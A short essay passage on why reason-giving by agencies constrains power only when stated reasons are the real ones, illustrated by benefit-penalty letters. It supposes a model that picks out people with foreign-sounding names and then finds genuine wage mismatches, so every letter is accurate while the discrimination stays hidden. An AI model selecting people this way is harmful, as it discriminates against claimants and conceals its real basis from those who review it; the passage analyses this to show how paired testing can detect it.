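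Human officials also give reasons that are not their real ones, as New York's stop forms showed. How much this matters depends on what the reason is for. To correct an error, a claimant mainly needs to know which facts and rule the agency relies on. If the letter wrongly says that she earned $500 in the week of 10 March, she can disprove it whatever process produced the letter. If the stated facts are true and legally justify the penalty, the penalty is lawful on its face.

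Giving reasons limits power only if they are the actual reasons. Suppose a model selects people with foreign-sounding names and then finds a real mismatch in each person's wages. Every letter would be accurate, and every appeal would fail. People with the same mismatch but other names would never receive a letter, so the claimants would have nobody to compare themselves with. A paired test could expose the pattern, which the letters would not reveal.
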